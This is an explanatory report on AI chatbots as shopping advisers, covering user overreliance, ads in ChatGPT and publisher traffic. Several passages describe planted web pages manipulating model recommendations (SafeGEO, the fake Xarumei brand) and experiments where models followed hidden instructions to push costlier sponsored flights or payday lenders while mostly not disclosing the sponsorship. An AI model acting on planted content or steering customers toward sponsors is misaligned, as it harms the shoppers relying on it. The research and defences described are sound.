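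The survey's sponsor, SmartCustomer, has an interest in the result. The company ran the review platform Sitejabber before it took its new name in March, according to its *A New Name for a New Era of Consumer Protection* (2026). A review platform gains if shoppers doubt chatbots and go back to reading reviews. The company's record is also a reason for caution. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, charged Sitejabber with inflating average ratings and with falsely presenting ratings and reviews as coming from people who had experienced the product or service. The company agreed to a proposed order that would forbid such misrepresentations.

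### Do people check less when errors become rare?

Defenders of chatbots can answer much of this by saying that the models keep getting better. If the 4Runner error disappears, it no longer matters that nobody caught it. OpenAI made a similar argument when Which? criticised ChatGPT, saying its latest model was the most accurate it had built.

People may check a chatbot's answers less as errors become rarer, and so miss a larger share of the errors that remain. There is good evidence of a similar effect in other work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who labelled items missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. In one of the studies, they missed more than half when only 10% of the items were targets, and combining several people's judgments didn't solve the problem. Their job was to look for targets, whereas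 shoppers may not be looking for errors at all.

The Microsoft experiments may show the same effect, because the hard pair always came last, after mostly right answers. Spatharioti and colleagues note that overreliance was more likely in that position. But they never put the hard pair first, so the results can't show whether the earlier right answers made people careless. In the second experiment, the plain-text group seldom followed up on either of its last two pairs.

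Direct evidence about chatbots and shoppers is hard to find. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, and by their descriptions, none varied how often the AI was wrong to see whether people caught a smaller share of errors when errors were rarer. Only one of the 18, the Microsoft study, had people choose between consumer products. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes closer because its researchers set out to compare people who had seen different numbers of AI errors. They expected people who saw more errors to bid less to use the AI. This tests whether errors put people off a tool, but not whether people who keep using it check its answers.

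A better model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios, in which models working alone identified the relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. The models in that trial, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and describing symptoms is harder than describing a vacuum cleaner. But even with a better model, a shopper can leave out a need or misread an answer.

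People may also be least useful for checking a model's answers to questions that are hard for it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's answers helped people when it was right, but when it was wrong, they adopted its answer more often than not. If better chatbots make mistakes mostly on hard questions like these, shoppers will struggle to catch them even if they try.

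Still, a more accurate chatbot can leave shoppers better off even if they check its answers less. The share of answers that mislead shoppers is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they miss. If 15% of answers are wrong and shoppers miss half of those, 7.5% of answers mislead them. If the error rate falls to 5% and shoppers miss 90% of errors, the figure is 4.5%. If shoppers already miss half of all errors, halving the error rate can't leave them worse off, because even missing every error would only return the share of misleading answers to its earlier level.

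In the first Microsoft experiment, people with the GPT-3.5 tool missed every error on the fifth pair. If ordinary shoppers are anywhere near as trusting, more accurate chatbots can't make them much less careful, so they get nearly all the benefit of the improved accuracy. On the present evidence, the benefit of fewer errors therefore probably outweighs the harm from complacency, at least for people who keep buying the same kinds of things.

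The reply is weaker if greater accuracy leads people to use chatbots for bigger purchases. Suppose a bad choice wastes a tenth of the price. A chatbot that picks the wrong £40 kettle 5% of the time costs its users an average of 20p per purchase. A more accurate one that picks the wrong £30,000 car 1% of the time costs them an average of £30 per purchase.

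## How sellers and advertisers influence the advice

The mistakes described so far are mostly accidents, but some people profit when a chatbot recommends the wrong vacuum. A seller can write web pages that make its machine look better to the chatbot, even without the knowledge of the company that runs it. That company can also favour a machine because someone pays it to. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) adds that the company might favour its own products. A shopper could see much the same answer in all these cases, but Qiu and Mei propose a different remedy for each: better security against outsiders, disclosure of payments, and competition law for companies that promote their own products.

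### Content written for chatbots

Website owners have long shaped their pages to rank higher in search results. Shaping pages to influence chatbots' recommendations is called generative engine optimization. Much of it is harmless. For example, a vacuum maker that states the noise level at each power setting in a plain sentence helps both the chatbot and the shopper. The practice is harmful when a page makes the evidence for a poor product look stronger than it is.

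Optimising pages for chatbots overlaps with optimising them for search engines, because chatbots find many of their pages by searching. PPC Land reported that Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, told publishers in December 2025 that optimising for AI search is no different from optimising for ordinary search. If he is right, checking a chatbot's advice against Google's results protects shoppers less than they might expect, since one well-placed page could influence both. But search results at least show the seller's name, while a chatbot can repeat a seller's claim in its own words with only a small link to the source, or none.

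Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, measured how far one misleading page can change a recommendation. They wrote 600 requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping research to find candidate products and pages about them. GPT-5.5 then divided each request into hard requirements and softer preferences. Any product that met every hard requirement ranked above any that didn't. Within each group, the researchers ordered the products by a score:

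score = α × (share of hard requirements met) + (1 − α) × (match with preferences) − penalties

The penalties cover problems such as safety concerns and missing evidence, and α sets the weight of the hard requirements. For example, if a shopper needs an air purifier for a 40 m² room and would like a quiet one, a purifier made for 20 m², even the quietest on the market, ranks below every purifier that is big enough.

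For each request, Wen and colleagues picked three products that weren't the best choice. They tried to promote each in turn by rewriting one page the seller controlled, leaving every other page truthful. Their 22 kinds of rewriting changed what the page claimed or left out, made its claims look better supported, or aimed the text at the model instead of the reader. They also wrote an honest page in the same ten-line format that still mentioned the product's main drawback, so any difference in results between the honest and misleading pages should come from the misleading content, not the layout.

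In the worst case, the manipulation raised the poor product's chance of reaching the top three by 83.2 percentage points, so the product must have ranked there less than 17% of the time without it. The share of recommendations that broke one of the shopper's hard requirements rose by as much as 63.8 points.

These are the largest effects rather than typical ones. The test also starts after the chatbot has found the seller's page, and in practice many such pages would never appear in its searches. GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading pages and helped decide which products were best, though people audited 60 cases. Still, the researchers changed only one page per case, and the chatbot had truthful pages to compare it with.

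Developers can reduce the problem. Telling the model to require clear support for important claims cut the poor products' appearances in the top three by up to 15.1 points. Making it list the evidence for and against each one before ranking anything cut them by up to 39.2 points. In one example, a seller's page claims that the cheapest plan of a meeting tool includes a certain login feature, while the pricing page shows that it doesn't. A model that has to write down both statements is less likely to miss the conflict. But no defence fully restored the recommendations made without manipulation.

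Shoppers could ask a chatbot for the same check, although Wen and colleagues tested it as an instruction from developers. Their study tested only models, so it doesn't show whether a shopper who read the same pages would have been harder to fool.

### An invented brand of paperweight

In late 2025, the search data company Ahrefs tested how AI services respond to planted stories, using Xarumei, a luxury paperweight brand it had made up. It first asked eight AI services 56 questions about the brand when only the brand's website was online. It then added an official FAQ page and three false stories, on a blog, Reddit and the publishing site Medium, and tested the services again.

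PPC Land reports that results varied widely between services. The two ChatGPT models answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly in the first round. In the second, they cited the official FAQ in 84% of their answers and accepted its statement that the company didn't disclose certain details. Gemini and Google's AI Mode at first questioned whether the brand existed. After the false stories appeared, they said that Jennifer Lawson had founded it and ran a workshop in Portland with nine employees. Perplexity and Grok also repeated false details. Claude kept insisting that the brand didn't exist, but it hadn't visited the website, so this was a weak test of its judgement.

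Ahrefs concluded that in AI search "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false". Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that an invented brand has no real history that could contradict a planted story. Nobody had reviewed the paperweights, and no outside source showed that the "official" site deserved more trust than the Medium article. The brand mostly declined to give details in its FAQ, while the false stories supplied them. Montti counted 49 of the 56 questions as leading, including one that asked for the paperweights' defect rate and so assumed they had one.

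Montti is right that the test can't show how chatbots treat well-known products. A false story about a popular vacuum has to compete with hundreds of reviews. But shoppers also come across brands that have almost as little written about them as Xarumei. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that ChatGPT's model relied much more on pages that named a company when the company was little known. The objection to leading questions is weaker, because shoppers often ask them. For example, someone who asks why one vacuum lasts longer than another has already assumed that it does.

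A person who searched for Xarumei might have found the same pages and noticed that they disagreed. The Reddit story named the founder as Robert Martinez, in Seattle, and the Medium article named Jennifer Lawson, in Portland. Microsoft's Copilot combined details from all three false stories into confident answers, which hid the disagreement.

The BBC also demonstrated a planted claim in February 2026. Such demonstrations show that planting claims can work, but not how often sellers try it or how often they fail. PPC Land also mentions a real-world case in which Lily Ray, a search consultant, found that Google's AI Overviews relied on articles in which companies called themselves the best in their field.

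### Fake deals and fake shops

An AI agent that buys products as well as recommending them can lose the shopper's money directly. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models on 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips, but Claude Opus never did.

If each model made the same number of trips, Claude Opus turned the deal down all 684 times, and the other eight models bought it about 42% of the time (37% × 9/8). Opus's true rate of buying this deal is therefore very probably below 0.5%. The result is weaker evidence about other scams, and an agent that refused many genuine bargains could have the same record. But the gap suggests that language models can avoid falling for a deal like this, and that the choice of model matters to shoppers.

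Nobody checked these purchases before they went through, so the results apply to shoppers who leave the whole decision to a chatbot. Someone who only wants advice would still see the deal before paying, though people often miss a chatbot's mistakes.

CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store this Black Friday* (2026) warns that chatbots accidentally steer people to fake shops that scammers have built with AI. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores This Black Friday* (2026), Spokeo found 65 fake sites that imitated 60 brands, and Podqi found that more than 18% of chatbot answers pointed to "fraudulent or invalid" websites. An invalid address may simply be dead, so the risk of fraud is presumably lower than 18%. Search engines have a similar problem, since Which? found adverts for dubious services around ordinary search results.

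### Adverts next to the answer

The companies that run chatbots have their own commercial interests. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for some American users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. In an example from Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), an advert for a grocery delivery service might follow the answer to a recipe question. OpenAI later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in August extended adverts to 31 European markets, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

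A mock-up from OpenAI's announcement, reproduced by software developer Simon Willison, shows a sponsored block for holiday cottages below an answer about Santa Fe. The block includes a picture and a button to chat with the advertiser. A shopper who asked about vacuums might see a shop's advert in the same place.

Advertisers pay OpenAI per thousand views or per click, and compete in what Qiu and Mei describe as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, so an advertiser can't simply outbid everyone with an advert unrelated to the conversation. If a vacuum maker bids £2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a carpet shop bids £3 with a relevance of 0.5, the vacuum maker wins by 1.8 to 1.5. It pays only the lowest price that would still have won, which is £1.67 a click (1.5 / 0.9). OpenAI may also use past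 chats to choose adverts.

Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei compared what they had officially announced by May 2026:

| Service | Adverts | What the company states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on the free and Go plans | Adverts carry labels and don't influence answers |
| Google's AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, inside the overview | Adverts come from its existing search and shopping campaigns |
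| Copilot | Below the answer | An "ad voice" explains how the advert relates to the conversation |
| Perplexity | None among its related products | Advertisers can't pay to appear there |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placement |

Google comes closest to mixing adverts with advice, because it can place them inside the overview. Anthropic makes the broadest promise, ruling out both adverts beside the answer and paid influence on what Claude writes. But a chatbot without adverts can still help advertisers elsewhere by sharing consumer data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research that found ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity share such data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics.

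If the companies keep their promises, adverts in ChatGPT currently interfere less with consumer research than those in some search results. On Amazon, Dash and colleagues found sponsored products listed above better unsponsored ones. ChatGPT's adverts appear after the answer, so they can still influence the shopper but don't push better products down the list.

The promise is hard to verify, though. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labels on adverts aren't enough, because users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answer itself to favour a product. OpenAI's financial incentive to do so is also growing. ChatGPT's adverts were reportedly generating about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

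### How often ChatGPT shows adverts

The most detailed count of adverts in ChatGPT comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and ethnic make-up. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations, based on 335 prompts, and saw 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

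There were about three adverts per hundred conversations. They were most common when people asked what to buy, appearing in 10% to 14% of those sessions. The adverts were clearly separate from the answers, and most promoted a company rather than a particular product. So a shopper who asked about vacuums was more likely to see an advert for a shop than for a rival vacuum.

Accounts from poorer areas saw more adverts. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to a fall of about 64% over a gap of $50,000. If one account saw an advert in 12% of its sessions, a similar account from an area $50,000 richer would see one in about 5%. This doesn't show that OpenAI set out to target poorer people, and Lurie and colleagues couldn't explain the pattern. They found no significant link with race, but warned that their sample was too small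 to rule one out.

Commercial trackers report higher and less stable rates:

- Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* describes a test of 500 questions in the mobile app, in which about one in five new conversations brought up an advert.
- Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found adverts in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses.
- cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* (2026) recorded a fall from about 26% in late May to under 1% by mid-June, and then a recovery to between 18% and 20%.

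These counts come from different questions and countries, and the firms behind the last two sell services to marketers. The swings cloro measured suggest OpenAI was still adjusting the system, so any of these rates could be out of date by December.

### When the instructions favour a sponsor

Labelled adverts do not change the chatbot's answer. A company could instead tell its chatbot to recommend sponsors' products, and researchers have tested how models respond to such instructions.

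Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions, hidden from the customer, encouraged but didn't require the model to prioritize certain airlines. When the customer asked for a flight, the model could choose between a sponsored one and one that cost about half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

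Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. A later study gives prices for this set-up of $1,200 to $1,500 for the sponsored flight and $500 to $700 for the other, a typical gap of about $750. If customers always took the advice, they would pay an average of $375 more per booking with GPT-5.1 and $210 more with Claude Opus 4.5.

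Models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. To see what they were responding to, Wu and colleagues also told them the customer's wealth and the site's commission. They then fitted this equation to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α − β × (extra cost / customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is how much it responds to the customer's interests, and γ is how much it responds to the company's. An extra $750 is almost twice the wealth of someone with $400, but less than half a percent of the wealth of someone with $200,000. Most models took this difference into account, but few responded consistently to the size of the commission. A site's chatbot might therefore favour a sponsor about as much for a small commission as for a large one. Some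 models, however, already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

Telling models to serve only the customer worked at least partly for many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

In another experiment, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and whether the model reasoned first. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any model's answers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least likely to favour sponsors, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A site that wants customers to know about sponsorship would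 do better to add the label itself than to rely on the model.

None of this shows that the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude favour sponsors. Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, and there is no evidence here that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic gives its chatbot similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic say that advertisers don't influence their answers. The experiments more closely resemble an assistant on a shop's or travel agent's own website, whose owner profits more from some sales than others. Search users face similar conflicts of interest, such as buying guides that earn commission on the products they recommend.

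### Asking for a comparison table

Shoppers may be able to defend themselves easily by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment in May with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added a short request for such a table to the customer's message.

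| | Sponsored flight, normal request | Sponsored flight, table first |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | 46.9% | 1.0% |
| Two OpenAI models | 53.0% | 0% |

A likely reason is that the model sees both prices in the table before it chooses, which makes the expensive flight hard to justify. Similarly, the defence that worked best in SafeGEO made the model set out the evidence before ranking the products. A vacuum buyer can easily ask for a table of price, noise and weight before asking for a recommendation.

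But the table had only two flights, and the model had both prices. A chatbot that never retrieved the cheaper vacuum, or left it out because of a sponsor, could still produce a neutral table without it. Maier and colleagues didn't test Gemini, Claude or any of OpenAI's recent models, so the request may work less well on the chatbots people now use.

The researchers don't expect a table to help with every kind of sponsorship. In a separate test, a customer in financial distress sought help from a model instructed to promote payday lenders. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named such a lender or loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did in 958 of 1,000. A table comparing the interest rates of three bad loans might lead the customer to the least bad one, when the better advice would be to avoid them all. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which could also count warnings against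 a lender, but they estimate that this affected fewer than 2% of replies.

Maier and colleagues' attempt to repeat the work also shows how fragile such measurements are. In a first run, the sponsored flight appeared to win only 4.7% of the time, because the model that graded the answers had run out of space and returned nothing. In another, sponsorships seemed to go undisclosed in just 3% of cases, because the grader had counted the word "sponsoring" in the model's private reasoning as disclosure, although the customer would never have seen it. After correcting both errors, they still found the main result, which makes it more credible.

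### Could anyone tell if an answer were tilted?

People may not notice paid content when it is part of the answer. *Monetizing Intelligence* and Qiu and Mei both cite experiments in which users did not recognise adverts in a chatbot's answers, in some cases even when the chatbot disclosed them. Some people found answers with adverts at least as helpful as those without. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites growing evidence that AI persuades people at least as well as humans do.

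Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference that an intervention makes to the chance of a recommendation:

influence = P(product recommended, with the intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

If a chatbot names a certain vacuum in 45% of its answers when the maker pays, and would name it in 30% otherwise, the payment adds 15 percentage points. A shopper who sees one answer can't know either figure. Outside researchers can estimate the 45% by asking the same question many times, but only the chatbot company can easily measure the 30%, by running the chatbot without the payment's influence.

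Because a chatbot's answers vary naturally, small biases caused by payments are hard to detect, even with access to both the paid and unpaid versions. Suppose a payment raises a vacuum's chance of appearing in an answer from 50% to 60%. An auditor would need nearly 400 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. On a page of search results, a shopper can see when a product is labeled as sponsored, but a hidden change to the ranking would be just as hard to detect.

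### The law on disclosure and audits

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. According to Wu and colleagues, the FTC applies it to rankings that look objective but secretly depend on payment. They think a chatbot that hides a sponsorship could break the same rules. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading advertising.

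Disclosure rules help less against content that sellers plant. The seller pays the chatbot company nothing, so the company has no sponsored recommendation to label. A false claim on the seller's page may still be illegal, but someone has to find it and identify who wrote it, which can be difficult if the page is disguised as an independent review.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets stricter rules for services that the European Commission designates as "very large" search engines, and the Commission added ChatGPT to that group on 31 August 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that such services must undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and deal with risks to society, including risks to consumers who buy online. These duties apply four months after designation, so OpenAI should have to meet them from around the end of December.

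Auditors could in principle compare answers with and without a commercial arrangement, which outsiders can't do. They would have to test the app as well as the API, since the two often cite different sources. The designation doesn't ban adverts or require ChatGPT to recommend the best product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Google's services are the only AI assistants with this designation, so people who shop with Claude or Perplexity don't get the same protection.

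The United States has no equivalent to these rules, but some politicians want tighter limits on adverts. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that would ban chatbot adverts aimed at minors. OpenAI already excludes under-18s from its adverts.

A general limit on adverts could have drawbacks, because a company that earns less from them may spend less on its service or charge more for it. *Monetizing Intelligence* examines this trade-off with an economic model. In the cases it plots, a mild limit always leaves consumers better off, while a strict one helps them only if adverts make the answers considerably worse.

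## Whether chatbots can do without review sites and forums

A chatbot can copy a vacuum's weight from the maker's website, but it needs an account from someone who has used the vacuum to say how well it cleans a carpet. Much of what chatbots cite for product advice comes from review sites and forums. If chatbots take readers away from these sites, they may reduce the supply of new reviews and posts they depend on.

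Chatbots summarise what testers and owners publish about products. Many publishers earn money from adverts and affiliate links, so they need visitors, and a summary gives people less reason to visit. With less income, publishers may test fewer products, which would leave chatbots with less to summarise. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, call this a possible "negative feedback loop in content supply".

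The harm would probably be slow and show up first with new products, because old tests stay online. Researchers could measure how much chatbots depend on review sites and forums by hiding them from a chatbot's searches and checking how well the products it then picks score in laboratory tests.

The argument fits magazines better than forums. According to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit made 94.6% of its revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. But the people who post there about their vacuums are not paid, so Reddit could lose income without losing posts. It would lose posts if people asked a chatbot their questions instead.

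### Clicks lost to AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview only 1% of the time. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

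Google doesn't show overviews at random, though. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and many of the people asking may only have wanted a quick fact. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data, allowing for each query's length and form and for differences between people. The gap in clicks remained. It narrowed a little as queries got longer, and detailed shopping requests tend to be long. They make no causal claim, because they only observed what people did.

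An experiment from early 2026 gives stronger evidence. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an overview, people who couldn't see it clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results, compared with 0.38 for people who could, so the overviews cut clicks by about 38%. According to ProMarket, a later version of the paper gives the fall as 39.8%.

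The two groups made about the same number of searches, so extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks. People with overviews also didn't report a better search experience. The top three results lost the most clicks, which is bad for a publisher whose vacuum guide ranks at the top.

Clicks on adverts didn't change. If the same is true of shopping searches, shops that pay for adverts keep their visitors while independent reviewers lose some.

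The loss of clicks across all searches is smaller because most searches don't produce an overview. In the September 2026 audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 134 of 351 searches for product advice (38%) produced an overview that the researchers could read. If clicks from those searches fall by 38%, and they would otherwise get as many clicks as the other searches, clicks from product searches fall by about 15% overall (0.38 × 0.38).

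The effect on Wikipedia was smaller still. Google introduced overviews in the United States in May 2024 and in Germany and France later, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the paper reported a 15% fall, which other researchers still quote. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger than 5%.

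These studies cover Google's summaries, and a full conversation with a chatbot may give people even less reason to visit a site. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode for every search, and those who stayed clicked far fewer links to publishers. But many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the change, so those who remained were probably unusually comfortable with AI. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites research in which people who adopted a separate chatbot, such as ChatGPT, made about 20% fewer searches, and the lost visits were mainly to smaller websites. Another study it cites found that adopters visited a wider range of sites, so chatbots may take visits from some small sites and send them to others.

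### Separating AI from changes in Google's ranking

Some publishers have lost far more than 15% of their traffic. UCLA Anderson Review reports that visits to Business Insider from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company then cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media, the company that launched The Verge, began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum attributed the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue to AI Overviews, and that the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90%.

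None of these is mainly a product tester, and AI can't explain all the losses. The period measured for Business Insider starts seven months before ChatGPT came out and two years before Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users. Changes to Google's ranking can also reduce a site's traffic, even without AI summaries. The Desk (2025) reports that Reddit's traffic fell in 2025 after a change to Google's algorithm made its communities less visible. Magazines' review sections face a similar risk from Google's policy against "parasite SEO". Agarwal and Sen's experiment avoids confusing the effects of AI with those of ranking changes, since both groups used the same ranking.

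The widely quoted share of searches that end without a click is also a poor measure of AI's effect. UCLA Anderson Review puts the share at up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026. In March 2025, when fewer than one search in five produced an AI summary, Pew found that around two-thirds of searches ended with people browsing elsewhere on Google or leaving without clicking a result. The two sources count differently, but most searches evidently ended without a click before AI summaries were common.

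*Everybody Calm Down. ChatGPT Didn't Kill Google* (2023, updated June 2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports lower click-through on comparison and "review-style" searches because the overview now answers most of them. It also says that click-through fell throughout 2025 and has since begun to recover. It gives no figures, so it can't show how much review publishers have lost.

### Questions on Stack Overflow and Reddit

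The best-studied case of a forum losing posts to ChatGPT is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. One study found that activity there fell by 25% relative to other websites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Another found an average fall of 14%, though an early version had found only 2.6%.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, list these estimates and point out a weakness in the first. It compares Stack Overflow with other websites, so it attributes to ChatGPT anything else that affected only Stack Overflow at the time. A large fall is still plausible, because programmers can run a chatbot's code and immediately see whether it works. Stack Overflow's strict rules also give people a reason to ask borderline questions elsewhere.

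A shopper who asks whether a vacuum's battery lasts three years can't test the answer right away, as a programmer can by running code, and needs someone who has owned the vacuum. Product forums should therefore be harder for chatbots to replace than Stack Overflow. They are easier to replace for questions about which specifications matter, since a chatbot can explain decibels as well as most owners can.

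Ibrahim and Zaki counted posts in 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, such as those for choosing computer parts, buying cars and comparing credit cards. They compared the counts from December 2022 through May 2023 with those from the same months a year earlier, and used 90 hobby communities to account for changes across Reddit. The number of posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

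The researchers also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when it could not have had any effect. In communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts fell by 18% after ChatGPT came out, but the check showed that they had been falling about as fast for years.

The comparison could hide a decline in shopping questions because the hobby communities include those for watches, mechanical keyboards, coffee and trainers, where people often discuss what to buy. If ChatGPT drew shoppers away from those communities and the advice communities equally, the difference between them would stay the same. The main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

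In 2024 and 2025, the advice communities had 24% more posts than before ChatGPT, again relative to the hobby ones. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews in the same period. Some of the newer posts were written by AI, but the share of these seems to have grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones, which is too little to hide a large fall in human posts. The researchers' software was worse at recognising AI-written replies than AI-written posts, and it missed most replies from newer models. This matters to shoppers because a forum's advice is in its replies.

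AI summaries can bring people to a forum. Zhang and colleagues compared Reddit communities that Google's AI Overviews can cite with adult communities that Google's rules exclude from the summaries. After AI Overviews spread to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the first group rose by 12% relative to the second. The increase was 2.3 times as large in communities based on opinions and experience as in those based on facts. A shopper who reads in a summary that owners complain about a vacuum rattling may well open the thread to see how bad it is.

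But after Google launched AI Mode, the extra benefit to experience-based communities disappeared for the number of comments and shrank by 59% for the number of people commenting. People who can ask the summary a follow-up question apparently feel less need to visit the thread. Zhang and colleagues' data end in July 2025, so they cover only AI Mode's early months, and they show no clear effect on new posts. Still, AI Mode works much like ChatGPT, so these communities could see similar losses as more people shop with chatbots.

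### Reddit's activity in 2026

Reddit was still growing in the second quarter of 2026, when an average of 130.3 million people visited each day, 18% more than a year earlier, according to its *Letter to shareholders* (2026). Much of that growth came from visitors who weren't logged in, whose number rose by 27%, compared with 7% for those who were. People need an account to post, so the growth in logged-in visitors is a better indicator of the supply of advice.

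Posting seems to have grown too. CX Today's *Reddit Believes Human Conversation Wins in the AI Era* reports that users added about a billion posts and comments in a quarter, and Webull's *Reddit (RDDT) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) notes that posts and comments per logged-in user rose in the United States and abroad. These figures cover all of Reddit, so they can't show whether people write more about vacuums.

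Reddit's daily audience then stopped growing. It still averaged 130.3 million in the third quarter, and the American figure was 2% lower than a year before. During October, visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average. Reddit warned that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if the decline continued. Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, blamed Google's AI search features. Changes to Google's ranking may also have contributed, as they did in 2025.

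If fewer readers arrive from search, fewer people could eventually join and post. That would be hard to see from outside, because in the third quarter Reddit stopped reporting logged-in and logged-out visitors separately.

Huffman also plans to require people to sign in to see most content, to deter companies from copying it. This could hurt shoppers even if owners keep posting. Someone without an account could no longer open a thread to check what a chatbot had said about it, and chatbots without a licence might lose access to the threads.

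### Lost revenue and lost reviews

The evidence shows that AI summaries reduce visits to publishers' sites, and publishers earn money from those visits. It doesn't show that people are publishing fewer reviews. Posting on Reddit, the best-measured source of owners' opinions, held up after ChatGPT's release and was still growing in mid-2026. It is unclear whether professional testing has declined, because these studies count clicks and visits, not products tested.

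A review site can lose some revenue before it has to cut testing. Suppose a site spends £10,000 a year on testing vacuums and earns £12,000 from 120,000 search visits, at 10p each. If it loses 15% of those visits, it earns £10,200 and can still just cover the tests. If it loses 38%, because nearly every search for its guide now produces an overview, it earns £7,440 and has to test fewer machines or stop. It could also keep publishing reviews without testing, as many sites already do, and then the number of reviews would not reveal the decline in testing.

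### Other ways to pay for testing

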